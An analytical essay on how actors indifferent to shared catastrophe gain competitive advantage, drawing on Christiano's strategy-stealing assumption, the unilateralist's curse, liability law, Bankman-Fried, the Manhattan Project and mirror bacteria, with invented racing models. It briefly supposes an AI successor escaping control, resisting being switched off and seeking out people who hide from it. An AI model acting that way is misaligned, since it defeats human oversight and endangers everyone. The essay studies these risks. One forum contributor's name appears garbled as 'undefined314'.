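# Recklessness as a competitive advantage: when growth maximizers accept risks to everyone

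## Why a reckless actor may have strategies that others cannot copy

A company that releases a badly tested AI system, or a state that runs a hazardous experiment, can endanger people who had no say in the decision, including its own rivals. When the dangerous method is also the faster one, as it sometimes is, an actor that does not mind risking disaster can use it, while a rival that does mind has to go slower. In AI safety, the main question this raises is who ends up with power once AI systems do most of the work of acquiring it. Bankers and weapons builders faced versions of the same problem long before.

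Suppose two people, Anna and Boris, each own a company with a powerful AI system that faithfully does whatever its owner asks. Both want to build a more capable successor. A month of testing would reveal whether the successor will stay under human control. If it won't, the harm will reach far beyond the company, perhaps to everyone alive. Anna runs the test. Boris asks his AI for the fastest route, and it accurately reports that an untested successor has a 95 percent chance (an invented figure) of behaving as intended. Boris tells it to go ahead without the test. Making his AI more obedient would not prevent this, because it already gave honest advice and followed orders.

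Anna and Boris are both *principals*, meaning people, firms or states whose goals an AI system serves. In the pure case, Boris is a *growth maximizer*, a principal that values only the growth of its resources or power and not the people or things a catastrophe would destroy. Anna is a *cautious actor*, who counts a catastrophe as a grave loss and gives up some speed to avoid it. The danger Boris creates is an *externalized risk* because other people bear all or part of it.

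Much depends on who is harmed. If the untested successor simply doesn't work and Boris loses his customers, that is a *private failure*, which harms only the actor that took the risk. Competition handles private failures reasonably well, because careless firms close and careful ones take over their customers. A *shared catastrophe* harms every competitor, whoever caused it. In the one case in twenty where Boris's successor escapes control, Anna is ruined too, and in the other nineteen she is a month behind. Her restraint avoids adding a second danger to his, but it doesn't put her ahead in any of the twenty cases. The *recklessness asymmetry* is the advantage an actor has when it can use productive but dangerous strategies that cautious actors will not copy.

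### The strategy-stealing assumption

The asymmetry matters because it is an exception to an otherwise hopeful argument. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considered an unaligned AI, one with goals that people do not share, competing with humans for control of the future. He proposed that for any strategy such an AI could use, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would "capture a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". *Flexible influence* means resources and power whose use can be decided later, such as money in a bank account. It suits people who do not yet know what they want in the long run.

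The term "strategy stealing" comes from the theory of board games, where a player who moves first can sometimes make a harmless extra move and then adopt whatever winning strategy the second player was supposed to have. Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* provides the supporting mathematics for the contest between humans and AI. In a unit-sum game, each player picks an action, and the players then divide a prize into nonnegative shares that add up to one. The division may also depend on some fact about the world that nobody knows in advance. Taylor assumes that the game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares.

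Under these conditions, a coalition that contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above one, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average. For example, when k = 100, an AI might hold 1 percent of the world's resources and humans the other 99 percent. The humans can divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and have every group independently choose its actions the way the AI does. All 100 parties then have equal resources and the same policy, so by symmetry each expects the same share. Because the shares always add up to the whole prize, the AI expects 1 percent of it and the humans together expect 99 percent.

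*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* restates the argument with a simpler example. A hedge fund with $1 million accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. It can protect what is left by splitting into nine funds of $100,000 each and having each copy the competitor's trades. All ten funds should earn about the same, so the original owner keeps about 90 percent of the total.

Taylor acknowledges that the proof requires the majority to know the minority's policy before copying it. The majority must also adapt that policy to its own circumstances, since a plan that works for an actor in one place may be useless to an actor somewhere else. She leaves open how it would do this. However, the 99 groups that make up the majority need not coordinate with one another, and each has to coordinate internally only as well as the AI does.

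In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, objected that the word "assumption" made the idea sound like a settled premise, when the suggestion seemed to be that people should work to make it true. Christiano answered that he had meant something one might assume for the sake of argument, and agreed that the research goal could use a better name. So the assumption is best read as a default from which to look for exceptions.

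### Where copying fails

Taylor's proof relies on the shares always adding up to one, but if a shared catastrophe destroys the prize, they add up to zero. A hundred equal parties with the same policy still expect equal shares, and the AI still gets no more than 1 percent. But the humans may not get the other 99 percent, because some of what the AI fails to get now goes to nobody.

Suppose the AI's strategy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying everything. If only the AI uses it, there is a 99.9 percent chance that something survives to be divided. If the 99 human groups copy it, and each adds an independent risk of the same size, that chance falls to about 90 percent. Copying lets the humans keep their 99 percent share of whatever survives, but it reduces the expected total by almost a tenth. That loss would not matter to a party that cares only about its share relative to the others.

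*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives two familiar reasons why copying might fail: humans may not understand what an AI is doing, or they may understand it but lack the means to do the same, as a human Go player cannot search as many positions as a computer. Neither applies to Boris's recklessness, because Anna knows exactly what he did and could do it herself this afternoon. For strategies that suit only one side's values, the essay suggests copying the opponent's way of thinking and applying it to one's own goals. That helps if Boris's AI is simply a better planner, but it helps much less if he gained the month by skipping the test, because an equally good planner that also cares about the outcome will advise Anna to run it.

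Recklessness is the eighth of eleven ways in which Christiano thought his assumption could fail. An actor that does not mind a catastrophe may accept a danger to everyone in order to gain influence, and people who do mind cannot copy it without accepting the danger too. His list is about unaligned AIs, but the reckless actor could equally be a growth maximizer with a perfectly obedient AI.

His second case concerns commitments that put part of the universe at risk. A party to a negotiation can gain by binding itself in advance never to give way. If its opponent has done the same, the two end up fighting and may lose what they were bargaining over. A party that does not care about that loss can bind itself more freely than one that does. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, describes how an AI could make such commitments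 by deploying subordinate agents bound to instructions that outsiders can audit. The group points out that this could help both sides, for instance by letting each promise to cooperate only if the other has made the same promise. It could also let several parties lock themselves into incompatible positions. Unlike the untested successor, the resulting fight may leave both parties alive, but with less to divide.

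Christiano, who raised the problem, judged that it "isn't a big deal" because he doubted that accepting such dangers would bring much influence. He conceded that this depends on technology. If the safe way to build a successor takes three days longer than the dangerous way, Boris gains little by choosing the dangerous one, but if it takes five years longer, Christiano's doubt looks misplaced. His judgement therefore rests on a guess about future engineering, and Anna would need a numerical estimate of the delay before she could rely on it.

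### The argument in five premises

For recklessness to be a serious competitive advantage, five things have to be true together.

1. Some productive strategies endanger everyone.
2. Some principals do not count that danger as a loss.
3. Cautious actors cannot copy those strategies without accepting the danger.
4. The speed gained becomes lasting influence.
5. Nobody stops the reckless actor.

The first three establish that the asymmetry exists, and the last two that it matters.

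The number of strategies that are both productive and dangerous to everyone is easy to overestimate, because much safety work is also ordinary product work. Boris wants a successor that follows his instructions, because one that ignores them will not make him rich, so he will run many of the same tests as Anna even without any concern for the public. He can gain an advantage only by skipping tests that she would run, which are those that guard against rare failures or failures that would harm other people. If these tests take little time and money, or if the failures they catch would mostly ruin Boris alone, skipping them gives him no advantage.

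If every principal in the race dreads a catastrophe as much as Anna does, they may still disagree about how likely it is. Evidence can settle some of that disagreement, and a warning that convinces one of them should tend to slow them all. Better evidence would not slow a true growth maximizer, because he was never weighing the danger. Pure indifference is probably rare, but an optimist or a competitor with little left to lose can behave in much the same way. Christiano, replying to Wei Dai, worried about the still milder case of people who hand their resources to an unaligned AI "that seemed like a good idea at the time".

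Even if Anna cannot copy Boris's method, she may be able to get his result. When the danger lies in trying something for the first time, Boris's success shows that the design works, and Anna may be able to license it, imitate it or hire the people who made it without repeating the original risk. This fails if Boris keeps the design secret, if the danger recurs with every use, or if one lucky success proves little about the next attempt. Where Anna can get the result safely, Boris has endangered everyone to do research that she can also use, so his gamble does not leave him dominant.

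Turning speed into lasting influence requires more than a head start. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of two investors who begin with $50 each, one of whom doubles the money every year while the other triples it. The faster investor holds 60 percent of the total after one year and about 98 percent after ten. In the limit, the fastest grower owns nearly everything, however small the difference in rates. But if the faster investor triples the money only once and then doubles it every year like the other, the split stays at 60 to 40. Boris therefore gains far more if recklessness keeps his growth rate above everyone else's than if it gives him a single boost, though a single boost might be enough in a winner-take-all race. He also has to reinvest his gains. The same essay notes that an AI that has a tenth of all power and uses it to make paperclips wastes a tenth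 of the future but doesn't threaten anyone's control of the rest.

Anna has the most direct control over the last premise, that nobody stops Boris. Christiano remarked that a majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. Another of Taylor's games illustrates how strong a majority can be when it does something other than copy. Every player names a number from a long list, and the prize goes to those who named the most popular one. A majority that secretly settles on one number at random takes nearly the whole prize, because an outsider has almost no chance of guessing it. But the majority has to act together. Each group can copy on its own, whereas stopping someone requires the groups to agree, and 99 of them may not manage it. Wei Dai commented under Christiano's post that if the strategy-stealing assumption proves too hard to make true, it would be better to try to get far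 enough ahead to prevent unaligned AIs from arising, or to coordinate the world's governments to prevent them.

Anna therefore has three options. She can match Boris by skipping the test too, which protects her share of the future but may make it less likely that anyone has a future. She can deter him by threatening a loss that would fall on him alone, so that he too would suffer from a gamble whose harms he had passed to others. Or she can join with others to forbid what he does through a *common rule*, a limit that binds all competitors. Anna was going to run the test anyway, so a common rule would barely burden her, and her own promise to run it does nothing to slow Boris.

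## Who counts as reckless: indifference, optimism, desperation and limited liability

The argument works only if some principals do not count a shared catastrophe as a loss, which is open to doubt. Boris may want only more resources, but he would lose his own if his untested AI destroyed everything. An owner with a large fortune therefore has a purely selfish reason to run Anna's test. This objection is correct for many growth maximizers, who will be careful about the disasters that would ruin them.

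It is weaker for disasters that would leave their property standing. A pandemic kills people but doesn't damage power stations or computers. Today it would still ruin Boris, because he depends on customers and technicians. If AI systems and robots filled all of those roles, he might lose very little, provided he had a vaccine or a good shelter. He could then be careful about nuclear war, which would burn his data centres, but careless about a pathogen.

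It also matters whether Boris wants a large total or a large share. Suppose he and Anna each own half of everything, and his shortcut has a 5 percent chance of destroying it all. Shares are undefined if nothing is left, so Boris has to decide how to score that outcome. If he scores it as zero, he will take the shortcut only if success would raise his share above about 52.6 percent. If he scores it as a draw, because no rival finished ahead of him, any increase in his share justifies any level of danger.

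Other principals agree that the catastrophe would be a total loss but take the bet anyway because they value outcomes *linearly*, meaning that twice as much is twice as good at any scale. A linear principal accepts a 5 percent chance of losing everything whenever success would leave him at least 5.3 percent better off than the safe route. Most people don't treat their own savings this way. They refuse to stake everything on a coin toss, even at slightly favourable odds, because doubling their savings would help them less than losing them would hurt.

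### Double or nothing with the world

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he was making money to give it away, defended the linear view in public. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, judging a gamble only by its average result. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that the answer was yes. Cowen then asked whether he would play a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing.

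Bankman-Fried did not turn the game down, but he raised two caveats. The two Earths had to be in separate universes, since otherwise people might have colonized the second one eventually anyway, and he wondered how a player could know that the odds were real. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence".

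Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02 (0.51 times 2), so ten rounds raise it by about 22 percent. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 840, which would leave 1,024 Earths; otherwise nothing is left. If play never stops, the expected number grows without limit while the chance that anyone is left falls to zero.

Bankman-Fried said he cared about everyone's welfare and didn't present himself as a growth maximizer. He would have counted the loss of the Earth as enormous, but no larger than the gain from a second one. The premise about indifference is therefore narrower than it needs to be. A benevolent actor with linear values can also endanger everyone for a small expected gain, and a cautious rival can't copy him either. He would respond to evidence about the odds, since he would decline the game at a 49 percent chance of winning,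 but he would not be moved by hearing how terrible the loss would be, because he has already counted it.

When Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud in March 2024, he brought up Bankman-Fried's answer to a hypothetical question. According to a courtroom report in Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), Kaplan called him a man who would stake all life on Earth on the toss of a coin. Kaplan added that Bankman-Fried knew his trading firm, Alameda, was spending customers' money on risky investments. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what someone would do. The use of customers' money is better evidence, because Bankman-Fried actually staked what belonged to other people.

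Linear gamblers may also be more common at the top than in the population. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Bankman-Fried was asked whether the richest people would eventually all be risk-neutral philanthropists. He thought this was probably partly right, and expected people who try to help the world to be over-represented among the most successful and perhaps also among the least. To see how strong this effect could be, suppose 10,000 founders each stake their whole fortune on ten bets in a row at Cowen's odds, while another 10,000 with equal fortunes keep theirs. About twelve of the gamblers will have anything left, but those twelve will own about 55 percent of all the money. Competition removes most people who take private gambles but makes the few winners very powerful, and they may then gamble in the same way with dangers that everyone shares.

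### Good intentions and bad estimates

Someone can do what Boris does without sharing his values. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can launch a project that affects all of them, and each judges its value independently, with some error. If the project is harmful, most of them will probably see that. But it goes ahead if even one member overestimates its value enough to launch it, and this becomes more likely as the group grows. Bostrom et al. call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

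The agents in their model are neither selfish nor biased towards optimism. Each agent's estimate is the true value V plus a random error. If V is negative, an agent wrongly judges the project worthwhile with probability 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. The chance that at least one of N agents makes this mistake is 1 − F(−V)^N. If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent makes the mistake about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 percent with four agents, 58 percent with five and 97 percent with twenty.

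If research halves the typical error, the chance that one of the five will act falls from 58 to about 11 percent. If the five instead agree to follow the majority, the chance of a wrong decision is about 3 percent, even without new research. Agents who cannot talk to each other can still allow for the curse by asking what it would mean if they alone were in favour, and demanding a larger margin before they act. An honest optimist has reason to welcome all of these remedies, since he wants the project only if it is good, but a growth maximizer would have no reason to defer to the vote.

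*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the practical lesson, noting that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg themselves doubt whether history supports it. They concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have stopped them. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that successes may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a push towards independent action did them good. History also records failures, such as the rabbit plague that the grazier Thomas Austin started in Australia in 1859 by releasing a dozen or two rabbits. But it is a poor guide to gambles that could kill everyone, because nobody would survive to record a failure.

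### Nothing left to lose

A desperate actor may know the odds well. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyse leaders who take their countries to war. The public usually cannot tell whether starting a war was sensible at the time, so it judges by the result and removes leaders who lose. The threat of removal deters reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to fight on, even when a well-informed public would stop the war.

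Suppose the leader would certainly lose office if he made peace now, but fighting for another year would give him a 10 percent chance of winning and keeping his job. Most of those killed would be other people. The threat of a harsher punishment for defeat might only make him more determined to avoid it. Evidence that the war is going badly won't stop him either, since that is why he is gambling. He might stop if he had a tolerable way to lose, such as a safe retirement. Similarly, a company that expects to go bankrupt unless its next AI system beats everyone else's might slow down more for a merger offer than for a warning.

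A solvent business can be in a similar position if it could do more damage than it can pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studies people and firms that could not pay everything a court might award against them. An owner with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all he can lose. For the same reason, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even if no one there is indifferent to the danger. Limited liability protects a bank's shareholders in a similar way by capping what they can lose.

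In an invented example, a precaution costs $1,000 and lowers the chance of a $100,000 accident from 3 percent to 1 percent, so it prevents $2,000 of expected harm and is worth buying. It saves the owner with $30,000 only $600 in expected payments, so he skips it. Under strict liability, where he pays for any accident he causes, the precaution is worthwhile for him only if he owns more than $50,000. Under a negligence rule, where he pays only if he failed to take proper care, it becomes worthwhile at about $33,000, because taking it frees him from liability altogether. Shavell proves more generally that owners with few enough assets take no care under strict liability, and that a negligence rule brings about proper care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does.

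Larger fines don't help once they exceed what the offender owns. Voluntary insurance doesn't help either, because the owner with $30,000 has little reason to buy it when seven-tenths of his premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on his victims. Shavell's remedies include compulsory insurance, a minimum level of assets, direct safety regulation and prison. He returned to the first two in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). Asset requirements can shut out poorer firms whose activities are worthwhile, and insurance weakens the incentive to be careful when the insurer can't observe the customer's care.

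All of this assumes a disaster small enough that someone is left to pay for it. A company worth $100 billion that could cause $100 trillion of damage can lose at most a thousandth of that amount, and no insurer could cover the rest. For losses on that scale, only two of these remedies still look usable: safety rules that apply before the accident and the threat of prison for breaking them.

Spite is the hardest motive to deal with, because a spiteful actor wants the harm. Evidence that a technology is dangerous makes it more attractive to him, and he may be willing to pay a fine to use it. Taking away the materials or equipment stops him, as it would stop the optimist and the desperate leader. Threatening force is less reliable, because it works only on people who have something they want to keep.

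### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

These motives are harder to separate in an actual decision than in theory. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, suggested that the heat of an explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe dismissed the idea at once, but Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, took it seriously. He thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

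The physicists had a reason to gamble, since they believed that Germany might build the bomb first, but they calculated whether it could ignite the atmosphere. In a report dated 1946, Teller and two co-authors concluded that however hot the air became, it would lose energy to radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. Reaching the necessary temperatures would in any case take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far bigger than any then under consideration. The report came a year after the first nuclear test, but the work behind it began earlier. undefined314, a contributor to an online physics forum, quotes a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled that Emil Konopinski had shown at Los Alamos that igniting the atmosphere was "incredibly impossible".

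The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. The figure has since circulated widely, often without its source. John Clark (2001), for example, answering a question about it on a mailing list, had heard it but could not remember where. There are good reasons to distrust the figure. Bethe remembered a proof that the disaster could not happen, rather than a small probability, and the 1946 report compares energy gains with energy losses without giving odds. A tolerated risk of three in a million is also hard to reconcile with Compton's remark about the Nazis.

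If the limit was real, how strict it was depends on whether future generations count. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day. Someone who counted only the living, and treated the harm as proportional to the number of deaths, would have accepted a larger risk to end the war a day sooner. But a person who also counted all future generations might have refused even a three-in-a-million risk.

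Calculations can also be wrong. Clark says the designers of the "Bravo" hydrogen bomb test expected at most 5 megatons and got more than 15. When James Conant, a senior administrator of the atomic bomb project, saw the flash of the first test in 1945, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

Compton still doesn't belong with Boris, because of what Compton said he would have done if the calculation had come out badly. The difference is hard to see in the project's actions, since a growth maximizer would also have gone ahead with the test once the calculation came out well. Outsiders rarely learn what an actor would have done if the risk had looked worse, so a record of successful gambles reveals little about the actor's motives.

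### Mirror bacteria

In a more recent case, scientists did find a serious risk. Every known organism builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in the journal *Science* asked researchers not to create one and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror infection in people, animals or plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it. Nobody can build such an organism yet, and the group thought this was at least a decade away.

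Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells. They changed course when they looked at the danger, which honest optimists should do but growth maximizers would not. They gave up less than an AI developer would, because the most likely commercial use of mirror biology is in long-lasting drugs, and chemists can make mirror molecules for those without a living mirror cell. The group did not ask anyone to stop that work. Boris might well survive a mirror plague with his machines intact, but he has little reason to start one, because the dangerous method would not make him grow much faster.

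That leaves people who are unconvinced and people who are malicious. The unilateralist's curse applies to the unconvinced, and it will get worse as more laboratories become able to do the work. Further evidence may persuade some of them. For malicious people, the warning also describes a weapon, so the time before anyone can build a mirror cell is best used to control the components and techniques it would require.

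## How much influence a shared gamble buys

When a dangerous method speeds up growth (building mirror bacteria would not), the influence Boris gains from it depends on how much faster he grows, how much danger he adds each year and how long the contest lasts. The following example uses invented numbers to show how these factors interact.

### Twenty years of competition

Anna and Boris start with equal resources and compete for 20 years. Each decides once, at the outset, whether to use a risky method that adds 5 percentage points to the user's yearly growth. Each user also adds 1 percent a year to the *hazard rate*, the probability per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. The disaster would destroy everything Anna and Boris own. Growth and danger both compound continuously.

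If only Boris uses the method, after 20 years he has e^(0.05 × 20), or about 2.72, times as much as Anna. She holds 1/3.72 of the total, which is 27 percent. The chance that no disaster has happened by then is e^(−0.01 × 20), or 82 percent. Her expected share is therefore 0.27 × 0.82, or 0.22, and his is 0.60. These add up to 0.82 because there is an 18 percent chance that a disaster has left nothing to own.

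Anna could use the method too. If the danger is an *additive hazard*, meaning each project adds its own risk, the yearly hazard doubles to 2 percent and the chance of survival falls to 67 percent. She and Boris stay equal, so each expects 0.34.

| Who uses the risky method | Chance of survival | Anna's share if they survive | Anna's expected share | Boris's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
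| Boris only | 82% | 27% | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Both | 67% | 50% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Suppose Anna and Boris both want only influence and score a destroyed world as zero. Boris does better by using the method whether Anna holds back (0.60 against 0.50) or uses it too (0.34 against 0.22), and the same is true for her. So both use it and get 0.34, although both could have had 0.50 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither of them cares about anyone else.

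A larger hazard changes the choice. If each user adds a yearly hazard of h, copying gives Anna 0.5 × e^(−40h) and holding back gives her 0.27 × e^(−20h), so copying is better for her only if h is below about 3.1 percent. Going first is worthwhile for Boris only if h is below about 1.9 percent, because he would give up a safe 0.50 for 0.73 × e^(−20h). At a hazard of 2.5 percent, neither would start using the method, but each would copy the other. If the method added only 1 point of growth, neither starting nor copying would be worthwhile even at a hazard of 1 percent, so the choice for AI developers depends heavily on how much safety work slows their growth.

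These limits hold only if Boris scores a destroyed world as zero rather than as a draw. If he does, he would never accept more than an even chance of disaster, whatever the growth rate, because his share can at most double, from half to the whole.

How Boris scores disaster also determines whether an agreement can help. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, distinguishes races that leave every participant worse off from contests in which good values are at a disadvantage even without such waste. Everyone in a wasteful race has a reason to agree to stop. His example of the second, harder problem is a "locust", a value system devoted only to growing and consuming as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Even an AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would sign a treaty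 against that, because it needs the resources for paperclips. A treaty raises Boris's expected share from 0.34 to 0.50 if he scores disaster as zero. If he scores it as a draw, he expects 0.50 with or without the treaty, so he gains nothing from it.

### What Anna gets from survival alone

So far Anna has wanted only influence, which makes her a growth maximizer with bad luck. A cautious actor also values being alive, and wants other people to be alive, whoever is in charge. Let w be the fraction of everything she values that survival secures by itself, and let the rest rise in proportion to her share of resources. An outcome is then worth

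(chance of survival) × [w + (1 − w) × (her share if they survive)].

With the original hazard of 1 percent, copying Boris lowers Anna's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points and raises her expected share by 0.115. She therefore copies him only if w, the fraction of what she values that survival alone secures, is below about 0.44. She would use the method first only if w were below about 0.35. Someone whose w falls between these values would not use the method first but would copy a rival who did.

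Most private citizens would probably put w well above one half, since their lives depend little on their country's share of world power. A government that thinks life under its rival would hardly be worth living has a low w, so it may copy the rival even if the danger horrifies it.

If survival secures 90 percent of what Anna values, she will copy Boris's gamble only if the hazard is below about 0.12 percent a year. If Boris wants influence and assigns disaster a value of zero, he will start the gamble at any hazard up to 1.9 percent a year. For this pair, the recklessness asymmetry lies between those two figures. Below 0.12 percent, Anna can do what Boris does. Far above 1.9 percent, only someone indifferent to his own ruin would gamble, and he would seldom survive to use the influence he gained.

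### Danger that copying does not increase

Anna's decision is much easier if the danger is a *frontier hazard*, which depends only on the most advanced project, so a second project at the same level adds no danger. This could be true if the first AI system above some level of ability either escapes control or shows that such systems are manageable. By the time Anna builds the same system, one of these will already have happened.

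Her copying then leaves the chance of survival at 82 percent and raises her expected share from 0.22 to 0.41. Because copying adds no risk, it is better for her at any hazard and for any w below one. Boris also ends up with 0.41, less than the 0.50 he began with. If he had expected her to copy him at once and minded losing everything, he would not have started.

Few real dangers are purely of one kind. Two companies that use the same design may share a flaw, in which case the second adds little danger. If their designs differ, or if each can lose control of its own system through its own mistakes, the second adds nearly as much danger as the first. If Anna's w is 0.9, she would copy at the original hazard only if her project added less than about 12 percent as much danger as Boris's. This also assumes that Boris doesn't speed up in response, a possibility that published models of races examine.

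### Private failure and shared catastrophe

Now suppose that the disaster ruins only Boris. He still has an 82 percent chance of surviving, in which case Anna ends up with 27 percent. In the other 18 percent of cases, she holds everything. Her expected share is 0.40, compared with 0.22 under a shared catastrophe. His is 0.60 either way, so confining the disaster to him gives him no extra reason to be careful if he counts only his own expected share.

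The gap between Anna's two expected shares widens with time. If Boris risks only his own resources, her expected share falls to about 39 percent after 28 years, then recovers and passes one half after about 66 years. It recovers because Boris will probably fail eventually if he never stops gambling. If the catastrophe is shared, there is a 52 percent chance that anything is left after 66 years, and in that case Anna holds less than 4 percent of what remains.

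Her recovery depends on there being only one Boris. If his half belongs to a thousand small firms that fail independently, about 82 percent of them will still exist after 20 years, and together they will have about 2.2 times as much as Anna. That leaves her with 31 percent of the total, even if the wealth of every failed firm disappears. So gambling can spread as a practice whenever the winners gain more than the failed firms lose.

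Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, concluded that when the environment varies at random, natural selection favours individuals who are less averse to risks that strike each person separately than to risks that strike everyone who takes them at the same time. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, give an example that shows why. A safe option yields one offspring, and a risky one yields either 4 or 0.25, with equal chances. If each individual's luck is separate, the risk-takers average 2.125 offspring. If they all have the same luck, a good generation and a bad one cancel out (4 × 0.25 = 1), and they grow no faster than the cautious. With shared luck, a population grows fastest when half take the gamble and half play safe, at 25 percent per generation.

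In this model, a bad generation shrinks only the part of the population that gambled. Each cautious member still has one offspring, which is why a mixed population does so well. This doesn't imply that selection also weeds out people who take risks with the whole world. If a bad generation cut everyone's numbers to a quarter, the gamblers would increase their share of the population in good generations without losing any of it in bad ones, and the cautious half would no longer protect the population.

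*On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (Robatto and Szentes, 2017) distinguishes changes in birth and death rates from disasters that suddenly cut the population. Only the disasters make it evolutionarily optimal to tolerate shared risk less than individual risk. But that attitude can spread only if another population escapes the disaster.

Market selection also fails to penalize risks that everyone shares. In *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Blume and Easley summarize their 1992 result that a market favours the investment rule with the highest expected growth in its owner's *share* of wealth. An investor who follows the best such rule eventually owns everything. In repeated betting at fixed odds, maximizing the expected growth rate of wealth leads to the Kelly rule. At the 51 percent odds that Cowen offered Bankman-Fried, a Kelly bettor would stake only 2 percent of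 his money each round, so this kind of selection works against investors who are reckless with their own money. But a disaster that destroys everyone's wealth changes nobody's share before it happens and leaves no shares to compare afterwards.

In later work by Blume and Easley, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives in the long run if people can trade claims on every possible future and total wealth stays within fixed bounds. Among equally patient traders, those with accurate beliefs win, because they buy claims on futures that others wrongly dismiss. To profit from an overconfident Boris in this way, Anna would need to buy claims that pay out if his AI fails. But she could never collect on them if everything had been destroyed, so the trade she needs does not exist. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) lists missing markets of this general kind among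 the reasons why selection for accurate beliefs can fail.

### Whether accidents are too rare to matter

Christiano gave a different reason for thinking that recklessness is a small problem. It seemed to him much easier to destroy humanity on purpose than by accident. If so, people who try to destroy it might contribute more to the total risk of extinction than careless competitors do.

Comparing the total risk from deliberate attempts and careless projects also requires knowing how many there are of each. Suppose a deliberate attempt is 100 times as likely to kill everyone as a careless project is. If there are 1,000 careless projects for every deliberate attempt, the total risk from careless projects is still about ten times as large. Far more people want to grow faster than want everyone dead. And a 1 percent yearly risk from careless projects is serious however large the risk from deliberate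 attempts is.

The comparison also has little effect on how Anna and Boris divide what survives. If the original example included a group of fanatics with a 2 percent chance each year of destroying the world, whatever Anna and Boris do, every expected share in the table would fall by a third. Boris's 0.60 for gambling alone would become 0.40, and Anna's 0.22 would become 0.15. Both would still gain by using the method, and if Anna held back she would still end up with 27 percent of what survives.

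Christiano has a better argument if accidental extinction is hard to cause in absolute terms. At a hazard of 0.01 percent a year, Anna and Boris could both use the method for 20 years with only a 0.4 percent chance of disaster. Anna could copy Boris with little added risk, and the asymmetry between them would almost disappear. Similarly, once physicists had ruled out the possibility that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, that fear no longer gave anyone a reason to leave the bomb to a rival.

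Loss of control over AI may be an exception. Most accidents can't adapt when people try to contain them. An AI system with goals of its own might search for people hiding from it, which a leaked pathogen doesn't do, or might resist attempts to switch it off. Its developers would have released it by accident, but the harm that followed could be deliberate, so the difficulty of causing extinction by accident would offer little reassurance. Christiano listed failure to align AI first among the ways his assumption could break down, and considered it the most important. His dismissal of recklessness therefore looks sounder for pathogens and bombs than for Boris's untested successor, although nobody has a reliable estimate of the yearly hazard from such a system.

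An AI that took control might leave people alive. Anna and Boris would both still lose their influence, so as competitors they would share the catastrophe. But Anna would keep some of what she values, so a less deadly disaster gives cautious actors like her more reason to join the race. If people survived half of all such takeovers, copying Boris would be worthwhile for Anna whenever survival alone secured less than about 61 percent of what she values, instead of 44 percent.

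### When an early lead fades

If Boris gambles alone and survives, after 20 years he has 2.72 times as much as Anna. Even if he then gives up the method, she would have to grow 2 percentage points a year faster than he does to catch up within 50 years.

She does much better if she can use his results safely and soon. If she adopts a harmless version of the method three years after he starts, his lead never grows beyond 54 percent to 46. Boris may also spend his gains. In the 1992 result that Blume and Easley describe, a trader needs the highest savings rate as well as the best investments to end up with everything. If Boris consumes an extra 5 percent of his wealth each year, the risky method no longer gives him an advantage, but it is still dangerous.

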